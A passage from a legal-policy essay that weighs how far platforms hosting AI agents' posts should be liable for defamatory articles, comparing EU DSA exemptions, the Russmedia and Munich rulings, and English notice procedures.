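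The EU's position is less consistent. Under the DSA, a host does not lose its exemption from liability just for looking for illegal content in good faith, so automated screening is fairly safe. Human approval is riskier because if a reviewer sees that an article is plainly illegal, the platform gains the knowledge that ends its exemption. A platform may also have to give reasons if it hides a post for breaking its rules, and holding a post for a long time could arguably trigger that duty. By contrast, the Russmedia judgment requires checks for sensitive data in advertisements.

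A platform that wants to hold agents' posts can reduce these risks by having operators approve them, as with the passkey confirmation described earlier, because its own staff then read fewer posts.

### Whether platforms should be more liable

Supporters of stricter liability can point to a gap in the American rules. The platform can remove the article in minutes, while the target may spend months looking for an operator who has no money or lives abroad. The Munich court similarly reasoned against Google that people would have too little protection if they could sue neither the linked websites nor the company that generated the claim. The Russmedia case shows that even quick removal can be too late. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues for holding chatbot developers accountable for the harm they cause, but that would not cover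 a platform hosting someone else's agent.

The main objection is that platforms would remove too much. A host gains almost nothing from keeping one disputed article online but could lose a lawsuit over it, so it would have a reason to delete accurate criticism whenever someone complained. Liability from the moment of publication would be worse, since the host would have to judge claims it had no means of checking. Large platforms could afford lawyers and reviewers, but a volunteer-run wiki might have to close to new contributors. In a 2018 ruling on search engines, which LG München I quotes, Germany's highest civil court refused to impose checking duties that would endanger a service people need to use the internet.

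These objections are convincing against a general duty to verify agents' posts, but much less so against a duty to act on a good complaint. Staff do not need to investigate a fraud accusation in depth when the target has sent proof that it is false. The English procedure also largely avoids the problem of judging truth, because the first step is to find out whether anyone will stand behind the statement. It would work better for agents than for human critics, who may have good reasons to fear giving their names. An operator who endorses the agent's article can claim it, and a whistleblower writing without an agent could keep stronger protection.

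Such a rule would need penalties for false complaints and a way to restore an article when an operator replies late with evidence. Even then, it would shorten the time the fraud article stayed online but not prevent its publication. A target who lost wages because an employer read the article on the first day would still need to find the operator to recover them.
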